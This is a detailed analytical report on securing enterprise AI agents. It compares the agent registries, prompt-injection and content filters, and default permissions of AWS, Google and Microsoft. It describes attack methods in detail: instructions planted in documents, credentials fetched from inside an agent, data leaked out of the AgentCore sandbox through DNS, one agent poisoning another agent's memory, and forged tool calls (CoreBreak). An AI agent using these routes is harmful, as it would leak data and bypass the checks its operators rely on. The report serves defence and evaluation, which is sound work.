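A central list of agents is useful because a company can't limit or shut down an agent it doesn't know about. But an administrator can connect only the accounts that the company already knows about. Registry sync can help find forgotten agents in those accounts, but it does little to find agents in an AWS account that a team opened without the company's knowledge.

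The company has to weigh this benefit against the danger of storing keys to several clouds in one place. Someone who stole the retailer's Bedrock key could delete the stock agent, or run it and tell it to order 10,000 lamps. The agent would place the order with its own permissions, so the thief wouldn't need access to the purchasing system, and the supplier would see a normal request from a valid account. With Okta's narrower permissions, a thief could learn what agents the retailer has but couldn't run or delete them.

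In its November announcement, Microsoft acknowledges that each stored credential is "another credential to protect" and introduces workload identity federation, which lets Agent 365 connect to another platform without one. An administrator first configures the other platform to trust Entra. When Agent 365 needs access, Entra confirms its identity and the other platform grants short-term access, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Microsoft says this works for "supported platforms" but doesn't name them in the announcement.

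Federation doesn't reduce what the connection may do. If the connection has permission to delete agents, an attacker who takes over a Microsoft administrator's account could still use the register to delete agents in other clouds. A careful customer would use federation where it is available and grant only read permissions, at least while the feature is in preview. Microsoft's manual lists all the permissions as required, though, so a connection with fewer may not pass the initial check.

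A spreadsheet may be enough for a company with a few agents run by one team, and it carries none of this risk. The register makes more sense for a company with hundreds of agents and many teams, provided the company can avoid stored keys or limit them to read-only access.

### The registries of AWS and Google

AWS and Google have their own registries, which they designed partly to help developers find and reuse existing agents and tools. AWS's was in preview by 9 April 2026, but Google's left preview first. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Registry release notes*, Google's registry entered preview on 22 April and became generally available on 18 June. It lists agents and MCP servers, and since November it has also been able to scan agents' add-on skills for security problems. On 30 October, Google added a preview feature for managing agents from several projects (separate workspaces within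 Google Cloud) in one place.

AWS Agent Registry became generally available on 31 August. AWS (2026) describes it as a private catalogue of agents, tools, skills and MCP servers, with approval steps for entries and an audit log. InfoQ (2026) reports that the software company Zuora, an early user, has 50 agents across its sales, finance, product and developer teams.

AWS's registry stays current more reliably than Microsoft's did in June. It detects agents on AgentCore across all the accounts in a company's AWS organisation. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, it updates when someone creates, changes or deletes an agent, and when an account joins or leaves the organisation. Nobody has to update the registry manually or provide a key, because AWS runs both the registry and the agents' platform.

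The AWS registry can also hold entries for agents on other clouds and on a company's own machines, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April. Its automatic detection covers only AgentCore, so someone at the retailer would have to add the agent on Google's cloud manually. For an outside MCP server, AWS can fetch the description from the server's web address and keep the entry up to date, which reduces manual entry.

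No two of the three registries appear to exchange entries. Neither AWS nor Google mentions such an exchange in its release notes through November 2026. Microsoft's sync copies information in one direction, and in June it read directly from the agent platforms and had no permission to open AWS's registry. If the retailer had approved its stock agent in AWS's registry, that approval would not have reached Microsoft's. The setup wizard that Microsoft announced in November can also connect a "tools registry", but Microsoft didn't specify whose.

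The retailer could build a combined view itself. Both AWS and Google let software query their registries over MCP, so a short program could search the two and merge the results. The retailer would then have to maintain the program and decide which registry to use when their records conflicted.

AWS plans something more general. In April, its roadmap included searching several registries as if they were one. In August, it promoted Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), an open specification under which each platform publishes its catalogue in a common format at a network address, where any registry can read it. HKU SPACE's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, a repost of AWS's article, compares this to the system that lets any computer look up a website's address. AWS wrote that it expects ARD to make discovery across clouds possible, so this was not yet working. If it succeeds, a register could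 list agents in another cloud without holding a key that can run or delete them.

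## Content filters at the model endpoints of AWS, Microsoft and Google

Content filters check the text that passes through agents, which a register of agents doesn't do. The three big cloud providers each offer a filter for the models they host. AWS has Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Google has Model Armor, and Microsoft has a set of guardrails in Foundry, its platform for models and agents. Microsoft's guardrails include Prompt Shields, which check for prompt injection.

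Many of these checks are machine-learning models that estimate how likely a text is to contain something harmful. The filter acts if the estimate passes a threshold. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes when Bedrock applies its checks. Bedrock first runs all the customer's chosen checks on the prompt in parallel. If one finds a violation, the user gets a message that the customer wrote in advance. Otherwise the model answers, and Bedrock checks the reply before passing it on. If it finds a violation there, it masks parts of the reply or replaces it.

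Suppose the retailer wants a rule that its customer-service agent must not include customers' identity numbers in replies or obey instructions planted in documents. The retailer sells in the US and Germany and runs copies of the agent on models from all three providers, so it has to set up the rule three times.

### Default settings

Microsoft assigns a default guardrail to the models it sells through Foundry, except audio models. The guardrail's harm filters cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and only customers Microsoft has approved can turn them off. Microsoft describes the detection of prompt attacks as optional, so the retailer should check that it is on.

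On AWS, developers apply a guardrail by naming it in each call to the model, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. If they forget, the call goes unfiltered. Since April 2026, administrators have been able to prevent this by enforcing a guardrail on every Bedrock call across a company's accounts, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*.

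Google's filter also needs setting up, and it may not block anything at first. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the command that turns on filtering for a whole project starts it in "inspect only" mode, where Model Armor lets violations through and records them only if Cloud Logging is on. The retailer has to run a second command to start blocking. The integration covers only Google's Gemini models, so the retailer would have to call Model Armor separately for any other model.

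The three providers also resolve conflicts between settings differently. A security team might set a strict filter while a developer chooses a looser one for a single agent. On AWS, both apply and the stricter control takes effect, according to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026). In Microsoft's Foundry, the agent's guardrail completely replaces the model's, so the looser filter applies. On Google, a template (a saved set of filter settings) that the developer names in a request overrides the project's settings for that request. The security team can limit how loose these templates are by setting minimum requirements for them in the project settings.

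### Keeping identity numbers out of replies

AWS can recognise US social security numbers without further work. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* also lists national identifiers for Canada and the UK, but none for Germany, so the retailer would have to write its own pattern for German identity-card numbers. It can then block the whole reply or mask the number.

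This filter doesn't check the arguments of tool calls or the results that tools return. It can catch a customer's social security number in an agent's chat reply, but not when the agent passes the number to a tool that sends an email. Masking also leaves Bedrock's call logs unchanged, so a number that a customer types into the chat stays in the log.

Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists six types of sensitive data in the basic configuration, including US social security numbers, and recommends the advanced configuration for others. The retailer would need the advanced configuration for German numbers. Google's data-protection service can mask text, but the integration with Gemini blocks the reply instead of passing on the masked version. A customer who asks about an order could therefore get no answer from the agent on Google, but a useful one, with a single number masked, from the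 agent on AWS.

Microsoft's filter for personal information is still in preview. According to Microsoft, its guardrails can either annotate text or both annotate and block it, but agents can use only the second option.

All of these filters can mistake one kind of number for another. AWS warns that a string of digits might be a user ID or something else, depending on the words around it, and that its filter works poorly on very short text. A reply that contains only a number is therefore hard to classify, yet it is the kind the retailer most wants to stop.

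### Catching instructions planted in documents

Microsoft comes closest to offering this half of the rule as a ready-made setting. It has one Prompt Shield for what users type and another for instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages. The document shield can also scan what a tool returns to an agent, which would cover an order note from Salesforce, but this feature is in preview and works only for agents built in Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service. When developers call a model directly, they have to mark where each document begins and ends in the prompt, or the document shield can't detect the hidden instructions.

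Microsoft also offers Spotlighting, which encodes documents so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than the user's request. It is off by default, makes prompts longer and doesn't yet work for agents.

AWS defines a prompt attack more narrowly, as something a user types. Every example in AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* comes from a user. With one common way of calling a model, the filter looks for prompt attacks only in text that the developer has tagged. The tags stop the filter from mistaking the developer's own instructions for an attack, but they also let the developer leave too much text unchecked. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* suggests that a developer may want to check only the user's question when search results come from trusted sources. If the retailer trusted its order records in this way, the filter would not check a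 planted order note.

The retailer can tag the documents as well, or use the company-wide setting that checks everything regardless of tags. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announces that filtering now also covers the inputs and outputs of tools at AWS's agent gateway. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes another option, a service that the retailer's own code can call at any point, for example after a tool returns a result. The service returns a score between 0 and 1, and the retailer's code determines what happens next.

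Google uses a single filter for prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training). The filter scans prompts and replies, but in this integration it doesn't screen attached files such as PDFs. If customers attach receipts, the retailer has to send those to Model Armor separately. Model Armor also checks each message without the earlier conversation, so it may miss an attack that becomes clear only over several messages.

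### Levels, languages and regions

Setting every filter to "High" would not keep the three copies consistent, because High has opposite effects on different platforms. On AWS, High is the strictest setting and blocks anything the filter suspects even slightly, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. On Google, High flags only near-certain violations. On Microsoft, High flags only the most severe content, although Microsoft labels it "most restrictive" in the same table.

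The levels in AWS's and Google's filters grade how confident the filter is that a text breaks the rule, while those in Microsoft's harm filters grade how severe the text is. An obvious but mild insult could therefore fail AWS's most lenient active setting and pass Microsoft's High setting. Microsoft's Prompt Shields have no levels and return only yes or no.

| | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Microsoft Foundry guardrails | Google Model Armor |
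|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Off until a call names a guardrail or an administrator enforces one | Harm filters on; Prompt Shields optional | Off; project-wide setup begins in a mode that only records |
| "High" setting | Blocks the most | Flags the least | Flags the least |
| Identity numbers | US, Canada, UK; custom patterns for others | Personal-information filter in preview | Mainly US; advanced configuration for others |
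| Planted instructions | Depends on what the developer tags | Separate check for documents | Same check as for users; attached files not covered |
| When settings conflict | Strictest control wins | Agent's guardrail replaces the model's | Template in the request overrides project settings |

Filters support different sets of languages, so a rule may be only partly enforced in some of them. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists about 80 languages for prompt attacks in the newer Standard tier, but only English, French and Spanish in the Classic tier. The filter for personal information supports 17, and Turkish is not among them. In the Standard tier, a customer who writes in Turkish would therefore have protection against prompt attacks but no reliable check for identity numbers, since AWS calls its guardrails "ineffective" in unsupported languages. A custom pattern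 should still help, because it matches characters regardless of language.

Microsoft trained and tested its harm filters in eight languages, including German but not Turkish, and says that quality may vary in others. Google supports several languages, but the customer has to turn on multi-language detection.

An AWS guardrail belongs to one region, so the retailer needs a copy in each region where it enforces the rule. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* indicates that the Standard tier may also send text to other regions for checking, which could conflict with a promise to keep German customers' data in one place. Google's customers face a similar trade-off. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, since August 2026 they have been able to get features that their region lacks by relaxing the rules on where Model Armor processes data.

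Even carefully matched filters won't stay matched, because the providers change them. AWS updates the underlying models automatically. Google planned to move customers on its "Stable" setting to a third version of its filters by 25 September 2026 and to retire the first two on 29 November. The retailer would have to repeat its tests after each change, whether it or a provider made the change.

The retailer could avoid much of this by using one filter for all three models. AWS lets customers apply a guardrail without calling a Bedrock model, and Google says Model Armor can protect applications on other clouds. TrueFoundry sells a gateway that connects to several filter providers and lets a company switch between them. With a single filter, the retailer would have one set of levels and categories, but its customers' messages would pass through another company's systems, and one outage could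 affect every copy of the agent.

### When the filter is unavailable

Google's integration fails open. Google Cloud lists three situations in which a request continues without screening: Model Armor is unavailable in the region, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. This happens even if the retailer has chosen to block violations. During an outage, a reply containing a social security number could reach a customer unscreened.

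If the template named in a request doesn't exist in the region that handles it, the request fails and the agent stops. A missing Model Armor service, by contrast, lets the agent continue without filtering.

Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API* describes a different assistant product, in which the customer can choose what happens when Model Armor fails. By default, that product rejects the request. The Gemini integration instead lets the request through to keep the service available. That may suit a chatbot that gives out opening hours, but it is a poor default for one that can read identity numbers.

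AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that a wrong guardrail identifier in a company-wide policy makes every Bedrock call in the affected accounts fail. Bedrock therefore fails closed on this error, and one typing mistake could take down all of the retailer's agents on Bedrock. The warning isn't evidence that Bedrock would also fail closed during an outage of the filter itself, which AWS's step-by-step account of how guardrails work doesn't cover.

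When a customer's own software calls the AWS filter, that software determines what happens if the call fails. MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy*, for a gateway that sits in front of models, returns an error only if the customer has disabled failing open, the setting that lets requests through unchecked. Heavy traffic, like an outage, can make calls fail. AWS's *Quotas* lists a default limit of 1,500 calls a minute for the scoring service and warns that the service may reject sudden bursts below that limit.

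Microsoft's guides to Prompt Shields and to Foundry guardrails don't cover outages either. The retailer should get an answer from both AWS and Microsoft before relying on either filter. Microsoft's responses include the results of the Prompt Shields check, so the retailer could partly protect itself by having its code hold back any reply that arrives without them. With Google, the retailer has to look for the results in its logs, which may be too late.

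### Tests of the filters

Independent evidence on these products is limited. Woods (2025) identified 13 security tools for language models, nine of them closed-source, and noted that they had received little formal evaluation.

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* compared the built-in filters of three major cloud platforms in 2025. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells competing protection. Its researchers sent both harmless and malicious prompts and counted how often each filter blocked harmless text and how often it let harmful text through. Both counts are essential because a filter that blocks everything has a perfect detection rate. The comparison is now mostly of historical interest because the providers have kept changing their filters.

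*Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, covers a larger set of nine filters, including those of AWS, Microsoft and Google. About two-thirds of the test prompts were legitimate and one-third malicious, with some deliberately ambiguous. All the filters protected the same small model, which made the comparison fairer, but the results may not hold for the retailer's models and tools.

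The most precise figures come from tests of filters that anyone can download. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts in 21 attack categories. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% correctly. Young also compared results on prompts from public benchmarks with results on novel attacks, and called the outcome a critical finding. A filter's training data may include the public prompts, so its score on them can overstate how well it handles new attacks. These results don't transfer directly to the three cloud services, but any benchmark score a provider advertises could be inflated for the same reason.

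ML6, another consultancy, has also compared guardrail platforms for use with agents, and concludes that balancing security and usability is often harder than it seems. A retailer choosing a filter would learn more from its own trial, using real customer messages and order notes with planted instructions in English and German.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

A filter that tests well can still produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, the retailer's agents handle 1,000,000 requests, 100 of which are attacks. If the filter detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests, it flags 90 attacks and 9,999 legitimate requests.

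It then catches 90 attacks and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 legitimate requests, which is 9,999. Of the 10,089 alerts in total, about one in 112 is a real attack. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 336 hours. If the filter blocked flagged requests automatically, it would block the 9,999 legitimate ones along with the 90 attacks.

Better detection barely helps. A filter that caught all 100 attacks would still raise 9,999 false alarms. Reducing the false-alarm rate makes a much bigger difference:

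| False-alarm rate | Real attacks flagged | Legitimate requests flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

This problem doesn't show up in test sets because they contain so many attacks. With Wavestone's mix of one malicious prompt to two legitimate ones, about 98% of the original filter's alerts would be real.

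This is why Google Cloud advises customers to start by only recording violations, measure the false alarms, and then turn on blocking. It also suggests starting with a medium setting for prompt injection, although a stricter one would catch more. The risk is that a company never moves beyond these initial settings.

The retailer could also apply its strictest checks where attacks are more likely, such as in emails from strangers, and looser ones elsewhere. Microsoft suggests exempting trusted sources from document scanning if there are too many false alarms. That makes sense for a returns policy that only the retailer can edit, but exempting order notes would be a mistake because they may contain whatever a customer wrote, even though they sit in the retailer's own database.

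### One layer among several, or false assurance

AWS presents filters as one defence among several and recommends combining them with checks in the application itself. Microsoft pairs its guardrails with separate products that look for unsafe settings and track sensitive data. In the invented example, the filter stops 90 attacks that would otherwise have reached the model, leaving ten for the other defences. Filters also catch accidents, where nobody is trying to get around them, such as a customer pasting a card number into the chat.

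Critics answer that the remaining attacks are the ones that matter. Archestra's *Secure Agent with Microsoft Foundry* demonstrates an agent that read a planted instruction in a code repository and then posted private information in another one. Archestra says Foundry's guardrails failed because they predict whether a text looks like an attack, and this instruction looked like an ordinary task. Archestra sells a competing product, and a single demonstration doesn't show how often the filter fails. But the weakness is real, because an attacker can write a request that looks like the ordinary ones the retailer's agent reads all day.

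Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past the filter, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. A detection rate that sounds high is therefore weak protection against a persistent attacker, unless the retailer notices the failed attempts and blocks the sender.

Filters do the most harm when a company relies on them and relaxes its other controls. A team that believes Model Armor will catch identity numbers may see no reason to restrict the agent's access to them, and may not know that the filter is only recording violations, not blocking them. A filter on a model's text also doesn't stop an attacker who exploits a flaw to reach the tools without going through the model, and limits on tool calls need separate rules.

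The retailer should use the filters, but decide what its agent can access as if the filters weren't there. A customer-service agent doesn't need social security numbers, so its account shouldn't be able to read them.

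## Default agent permissions on Google Cloud and AWS

A company can restrict what an agent reaches only if it knows which account the agent runs under. On a managed runtime, the cloud provider often supplies that account automatically to help developers start quickly. Unit 42 examined these default accounts on Google Cloud and AWS in two studies published in 2026. Both defaults granted more permissions than the accounts' work required, violating the principle of least privilege. Both reports advertise products from Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, that look for excessive permissions. But AWS confirmed the finding about its own roles, and Google rewrote its documentation in response.

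### How an agent gets its credentials

An agent on either runtime can get temporary credentials for its account from its machine's metadata service, an internal address, so its code doesn't need to contain a password. The agent's software fetches the credentials when it has to open a file or call another cloud service.

The metadata service can't distinguish the agent's own code from an attacker's. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM" can get the credentials. An attacker who runs a few lines of code inside the retailer's agent could therefore act with all of the agent's permissions. Prompt injection may be enough if the agent has a tool for running code. Otherwise the attacker needs a malicious tool or a software flaw such as CVE-2026-18830, which affected how three vendors' agent frameworks ran tools.

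Unit 42 found that the metadata service in AWS's AgentCore answered simple web requests without first requiring a session token, which made it easier to abuse. If an agent had a flaw, found in some web applications, that let an outsider make it fetch any address they chose, the outsider could have obtained the agent's credentials without running any code. Since 14 February 2026, newly deployed agents have required the token. Customers have to change older agents themselves, and AgentCore's browser and code-running tools still accept both kinds of request by default.

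### Google's default service agent

Unit 42's *Double Agents* covers Vertex AI Agent Engine (now Agent Runtime), the Google service that runs the retailer's customer-service agent. By default, Google ran AI agents there under a "service agent", which is an account, not an AI agent, that Google manages so that one of its services can work inside a customer's project. According to Google Cloud's *Service agents*, Google automatically grants this account a role on the project. Each project has one service agent per product, so by default all the AI agents in a project shared the same permissions.

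These permissions included listing and reading every storage bucket (a container for files) in the project. If the retailer kept invoices and staff records in the same project, its customer-service agent could read them, although it needs only the order data in Salesforce. XM Cyber, another security company, found that the same account could also read all chat sessions and the agents' memories.

Unit 42's researchers built an agent with a tool that fetched the service agent's credentials and returned them in its reply. With these credentials, they could read all the stored files in the test project. They could also download software images from Google's repositories that contain the core of the runtime and are closed to ordinary customer accounts, and list other restricted images they hadn't known about.

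Google told Unit 42 that separate controls prevent the service agent from altering production images. The researchers could therefore read Google's code but could not plant code in other customers' agents.

The credentials also had broad "scopes", which limit the Google services an access token can address. The default scopes included Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers could not edit them. The researchers didn't reach anyone's email, because the account also needed permission to read it and had none by default. If an administrator later granted that permission, the scopes would not have blocked access.

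The researchers wrote the malicious agent themselves, so the study shows what an attacker could do after taking over an agent, but not how likely a takeover is. Unit 42 suggests a company might deploy a ready-made agent from the internet that has a similar tool hidden inside. An employee could also use this method if they had permission to deploy agents but not to read the company's files.

Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and how. It also advised customers to "bring your own service account", which means creating an account for the agent with only the permissions it needs. Google has since changed the deployment process, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. Unit 42 does not report that Google reduced the default account's permissions or withdrew its access to the repositories.

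Google now has a better alternative called Agent Identity, which gives each agent its own identity. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, the agent can by default use models and its own logs, metrics, chat sessions, memories and sandboxes. It needs a separate grant to access the customer's stored files. Developers have to select Agent Identity when they create the agent; otherwise it runs under a service agent or a service account, as before.

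Agent Identity also makes stolen credentials less useful. According to Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security*, Google ties each access token to a certificate held by the agent, so a copied token fails outside the agent's runtime. This protection doesn't stop malicious code inside the runtime from using the agent's permissions. Customers can turn the protection off to let agents share tokens, although Google strongly discourages this.

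### AWS's starter toolkit

On AgentCore, each agent runs under an execution role, a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. AWS offered a starter toolkit that builds and deploys an agent with a few commands. According to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the toolkit creates an execution role if the developer doesn't name one.

Unit 42 found that these automatic roles used wildcards, which cover every resource of a certain type in the AWS account. An agent with such a role could:

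- read and change the memories of every other AgentCore agent
- download software images from every repository, including those unrelated to agents
- run code in every code interpreter, with the permissions of that interpreter
- call every other agent, including agents with more access than its own

Suppose the retailer moved its stock agent to AgentCore and used the toolkit to deploy a second agent there to answer staff questions about holidays. An attacker who took over the holiday agent could write a false record into the stock agent's memory, such as a note that lamps had sold out. The stock agent might then order thousands more.

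To do this, the attacker would need the identifier of the stock agent's memory. In Unit 42's test, the target agent's identifier was in a configuration file inside its software image, and the role let any agent download that image. The researchers downloaded the image and recovered the identifier. They say the permissions would allow the last step, reading or altering the memory.

The attack works only if the attacker already controls one agent, the company has kept the automatic role, and both agents are in the same AWS account. Putting the stock agent in its own account would have protected it from the holiday agent.

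BeyondTrust (2026), which sells access-management software, says the toolkit's default role could also read every storage bucket in the AWS account and had full access to the account's DynamoDB databases and stored secrets. Unit 42 does not list these permissions, perhaps because it examined a different version of the toolkit.

AWS told Unit 42 that the automatic roles do not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing, and it recommends that customers write their own role for each production agent.

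AWS now directs new projects to a different tool, the AgentCore CLI. The sample execution role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* doesn't let an agent use other agents' memories, run code interpreters or call other agents, but it still lets the agent download images from every repository in the account's region. The agent could read another agent's code and configuration, though it could no longer use the identifier found there to change the other agent's memory. AWS's toolkit guide shows how to limit the download permission to a single repository.

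Elsewhere, AWS has made broad automatic roles more common. On 12 August 2026, it released role manager, which creates roles as customers set up services (AWS, 2026). AWS can't know in advance what permissions a customer's own code will need, so role manager attaches a policy called PowerUserAccess to roles used to run that code. AWS says this policy gives access to AWS services but not to the management of permissions or account settings. If the retailer ran an agent on Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs, role manager would give the agent a role with this policy. *Overview of role templates* lists eight services, five of which use the same broad template.

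AWS recommends that customers disable role manager, which creates roles automatically, and narrow the roles it has created before a system goes live. According to AWS's *Create roles automatically with role manager*, the feature is off by default in most accounts. It is on in accounts created through AWS's new sign-up process, and those customers have to activate advanced features before they can turn it off. AWS's AgentCore guide says that role manager can also supply an agent's role, but the list of templates has no entry for AgentCore. Customers who use role manager for an agent should check the role's permissions themselves.

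### Name lookups from the AgentCore sandbox

AgentCore's code interpreter runs code that a model writes, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. AWS advertised the interpreter's "sandbox" mode as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust found that code in the sandbox could still look up public domain names through DNS, the system that translates them into numerical addresses.

Malicious code can use these lookups to send out stolen data. It hides the data in the name it looks up, which whoever runs the domain's DNS server can see. The server's response can carry instructions back to the code.

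BeyondTrust researchers planted instructions in a spreadsheet that led an AI agent to run their code in the interpreter. They then sent commands to the interpreter through DNS and retrieved invented customer records, access keys and financial data from a storage bucket. A real attacker would also have to get code into the interpreter, and the interpreter's role would need access to valuable data. Unit 42, which reported the same weakness separately, notes that customers might give a sandboxed interpreter a more powerful role because they trust the sandbox.

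BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but had withdrawn it by 17 November. In December it decided to leave the sandbox unchanged and revise the documentation, which now describes only "limited external network access". AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected", because the interpreter needs DNS to reach Amazon's storage service.

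BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the DNS channel on 15 April. Older passages on BeyondTrust's page still describe the problem as unfixed, but according to the page's update, this method of stealing data no longer works.

Before the fix, AWS advised customers who needed complete isolation to use "VPC mode", which connects the interpreter to a private network that the customer controls. Gębala reports in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that on 26 April this mode still let DNS lookups out unless the customer had added a DNS firewall. AWS recommends controlling DNS in VPC mode, but a customer who switched to it without adding the firewall would have been more exposed to this attack after 15 April than one who stayed in the sandbox.

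### The identity models compared

The table compares the accounts agents use on AWS and Google Cloud with the Entra Agent ID that Microsoft gives agents in its register.

| | AWS execution role | Google default service agent | Google Agent Identity | Microsoft Entra Agent ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of identity | A role that the agent takes on | An account that Google manages, one per project and product | A separate identity for each agent | An entry in Microsoft's directory that represents the agent |
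| Default scope | Depends on the tool that creates the role; the starter toolkit's role covered the whole account | In Unit 42's study, every storage bucket in the project | Models and the agent's own logs, sessions and memories | Registering an imported agent leaves the permissions of its existing account unchanged |
| Lifetime of credentials | Temporary | Temporary; the token works outside the runtime | Certificate valid for 24 hours; tokens tied to it | Tokens work until they expire; Entra can stop issuing new ones |
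| Who can narrow it | The customer, by editing or replacing the role | The customer, by substituting its own service account | The customer, through grants, denials and boundaries | The customer in Entra, but only for services that accept Entra's tokens |

Short-lived credentials give limited protection against malicious code inside the agent, because the code can request new ones from the metadata service whenever the old ones expire. A short lifetime mainly limits an attacker who has copied the credentials and then lost access to the agent.

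### What least privilege requires in each cloud

On AWS, most of the work is writing roles. The retailer's stock agent needs a role that names the exact memory, repository and model it uses. If the agent has a code interpreter, the interpreter needs a separate role. BeyondTrust warns that AgentCore's runtime, gateway and code interpreter can all use the same roles, so it is easy to reuse one in the wrong place. For example, reusing a gateway's role for a code interpreter could let the interpreter read stored passwords it doesn't need.

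An execution role applies to everything the agent does. AWS says customers can't narrow it for individual requests in the runtime's settings. A stock agent that places orders once a day therefore has permission to place them at any time, including while it reads emails from strangers. Developers can reduce this risk by having the agent request a narrower, temporary role for each task, but they have to build this into the agent's code.

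AWS's Access Analyzer can suggest a policy based on the permissions an agent used during a recorded period. If the agent runs a stocktake only in January, a policy based on its activity in autumn could make the stocktake fail. AWS also recommends a permission boundary, which limits the agent's permissions even if someone later gives it a broader policy.

AWS also advises that an agent's role should have no more privileges than whoever can call the agent. This makes sense for an assistant that employees use directly. It works less well for a public chatbot, because the retailer's web server calls the agent on the customer's behalf, and that server may have far more access than any customer should.

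On Google Cloud, the retailer first has to replace the default account with its own service account or Agent Identity. It then grants the new identity access to specific resources. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI access control with IAM* warns that predefined roles often contain more permissions than a customer needs, so the retailer may have to create its own.

Google lets administrators grant a role to all agents in a project or organisation at once. It suggests doing this for basic needs such as logging, and granting access to sensitive data to agents individually. An administrator who granted file access to a whole group of agents would recreate the problem that Unit 42 found.

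Agent Identity also requires some upkeep. According to Google Cloud, a replacement agent gets a new identity even if its name and code are the same, so an administrator has to grant its permissions again. The old agent's grants stay in the settings until someone removes them. If every redeployment breaks an agent's access, a busy team may be tempted to use a group grant.

If the retailer uses Microsoft's register, it may have to manage permissions in two places, because limits in Entra don't reduce the permissions of an agent's AWS role. An administrator who sees a tightly restricted agent in Entra could wrongly conclude that the agent has little access anywhere.

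None of these settings limits what the customer-service agent can do through its Salesforce account. Salesforce permissions tend to allow all refunds or none, so limiting the refund amount requires a rule on the tool call itself, such as one written in Cedar, AWS's policy language.

### Vulnerabilities or customer mistakes

Some of these problems were clearly the providers' fault. A customer couldn't have caused or fixed the access to Google's private repositories, because Google controlled both the repositories and the default account. AWS was responsible for the sandbox, since customers had relied on its promise of complete isolation. AWS was inconsistent about the problem, rating its severity 7.5 out of 10 but saying the service was working as expected.

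Responsibility for the broad default permissions is more divided. Customers could always have supplied their own accounts, and AWS can fairly say that its starter toolkit is meant for getting started. But AWS added its warning only after Unit 42's report, so earlier users had less reason to suspect the role. The warning also doesn't change the permissions of agents that are already running, and Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* notes that companies that missed it are still exposed in production.

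The argument for broad defaults is that narrow ones would make many first attempts fail, and beginners often can't tell which permission is missing. AWS makes a similar argument for role manager, which lets customers build first and refine permissions later. But nothing forces customers to remove excess permissions before an attacker uses them, because, unlike missing permissions, they don't stop the agent from working.

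It would be safer for providers to offer broad roles only in accounts marked for testing, and to refuse to deploy production agents that have these roles. Customers can partly do this themselves. According to AWS, administrators can use an organisation-wide policy to control which accounts may use role manager.

### What a protection platform could have found

A platform that reads permissions could have found most of the excess access before an attack. Veza says its platform can show each agent on Vertex AI, the account the agent runs as, and every storage bucket and database that account can reach. Wiz's graph maps the same kind of links. Either product should show the retailer a path from the public chat page to the staff records.

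A security platform has to support the service it is checking, and in November 2025 Palo Alto Networks' own products did not yet support agents on Google Cloud. The platform must also account for what each permission lets an agent do. If it treats AgentCore's memories as ordinary application data, it might report a wildcard role without explaining that one agent could change another's instructions.

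A permissions check would also flag harmless roles, such as a wildcard role in a test account with one agent and no real data. The platform therefore has to rank its findings by exposure and reachable data, as Wiz's graph does.

The other two problems would not have shown up in the customer's settings. Google's repositories were outside the customer's project, and Unit 42 learned of them from a deployment log. The interpreter was set to "sandbox", and only a lookup from inside it showed that the isolation was incomplete.

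Finding such gaps requires a live test. Mitigant has built a repeatable test for the AgentCore weakness, using a malicious agent and a victim agent in the same account. The retailer could run a similar test with harmless data, in which an agent tries to open a forbidden file, read another agent's memory and look up an outside domain name. As with content filters, it would have to repeat the test regularly. A test of the AgentCore sandbox that could have passed in the first days of November 2025 would have failed at the end of the month.

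## A flaw in how agent frameworks from three vendors ran tools

An attacker can sometimes misuse an agent without fooling its model. On 5 August 2026, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, the researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented CoreBreak, an attack that made agent software run a tool that no model had called. *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026* (Rousseau, 2026) previewed the talk as a study of how attackers can use agents on managed platforms to steal credentials.

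The weakness affected software from AWS, Google and Vercel, a company that makes tools for web developers. All three had released fixes by 31 July, before the talk.

### The missing check

An agent framework should run a tool only if the tool call came from the model. According to trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, a security practitioner's analysis, the affected products did not reliably check where calls came from.

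The retailer's refund tool, for example, should run only after the model has read a complaint and decided on a refund. Without the check, an attacker who got the framework to accept a forged call could trigger the refund directly.

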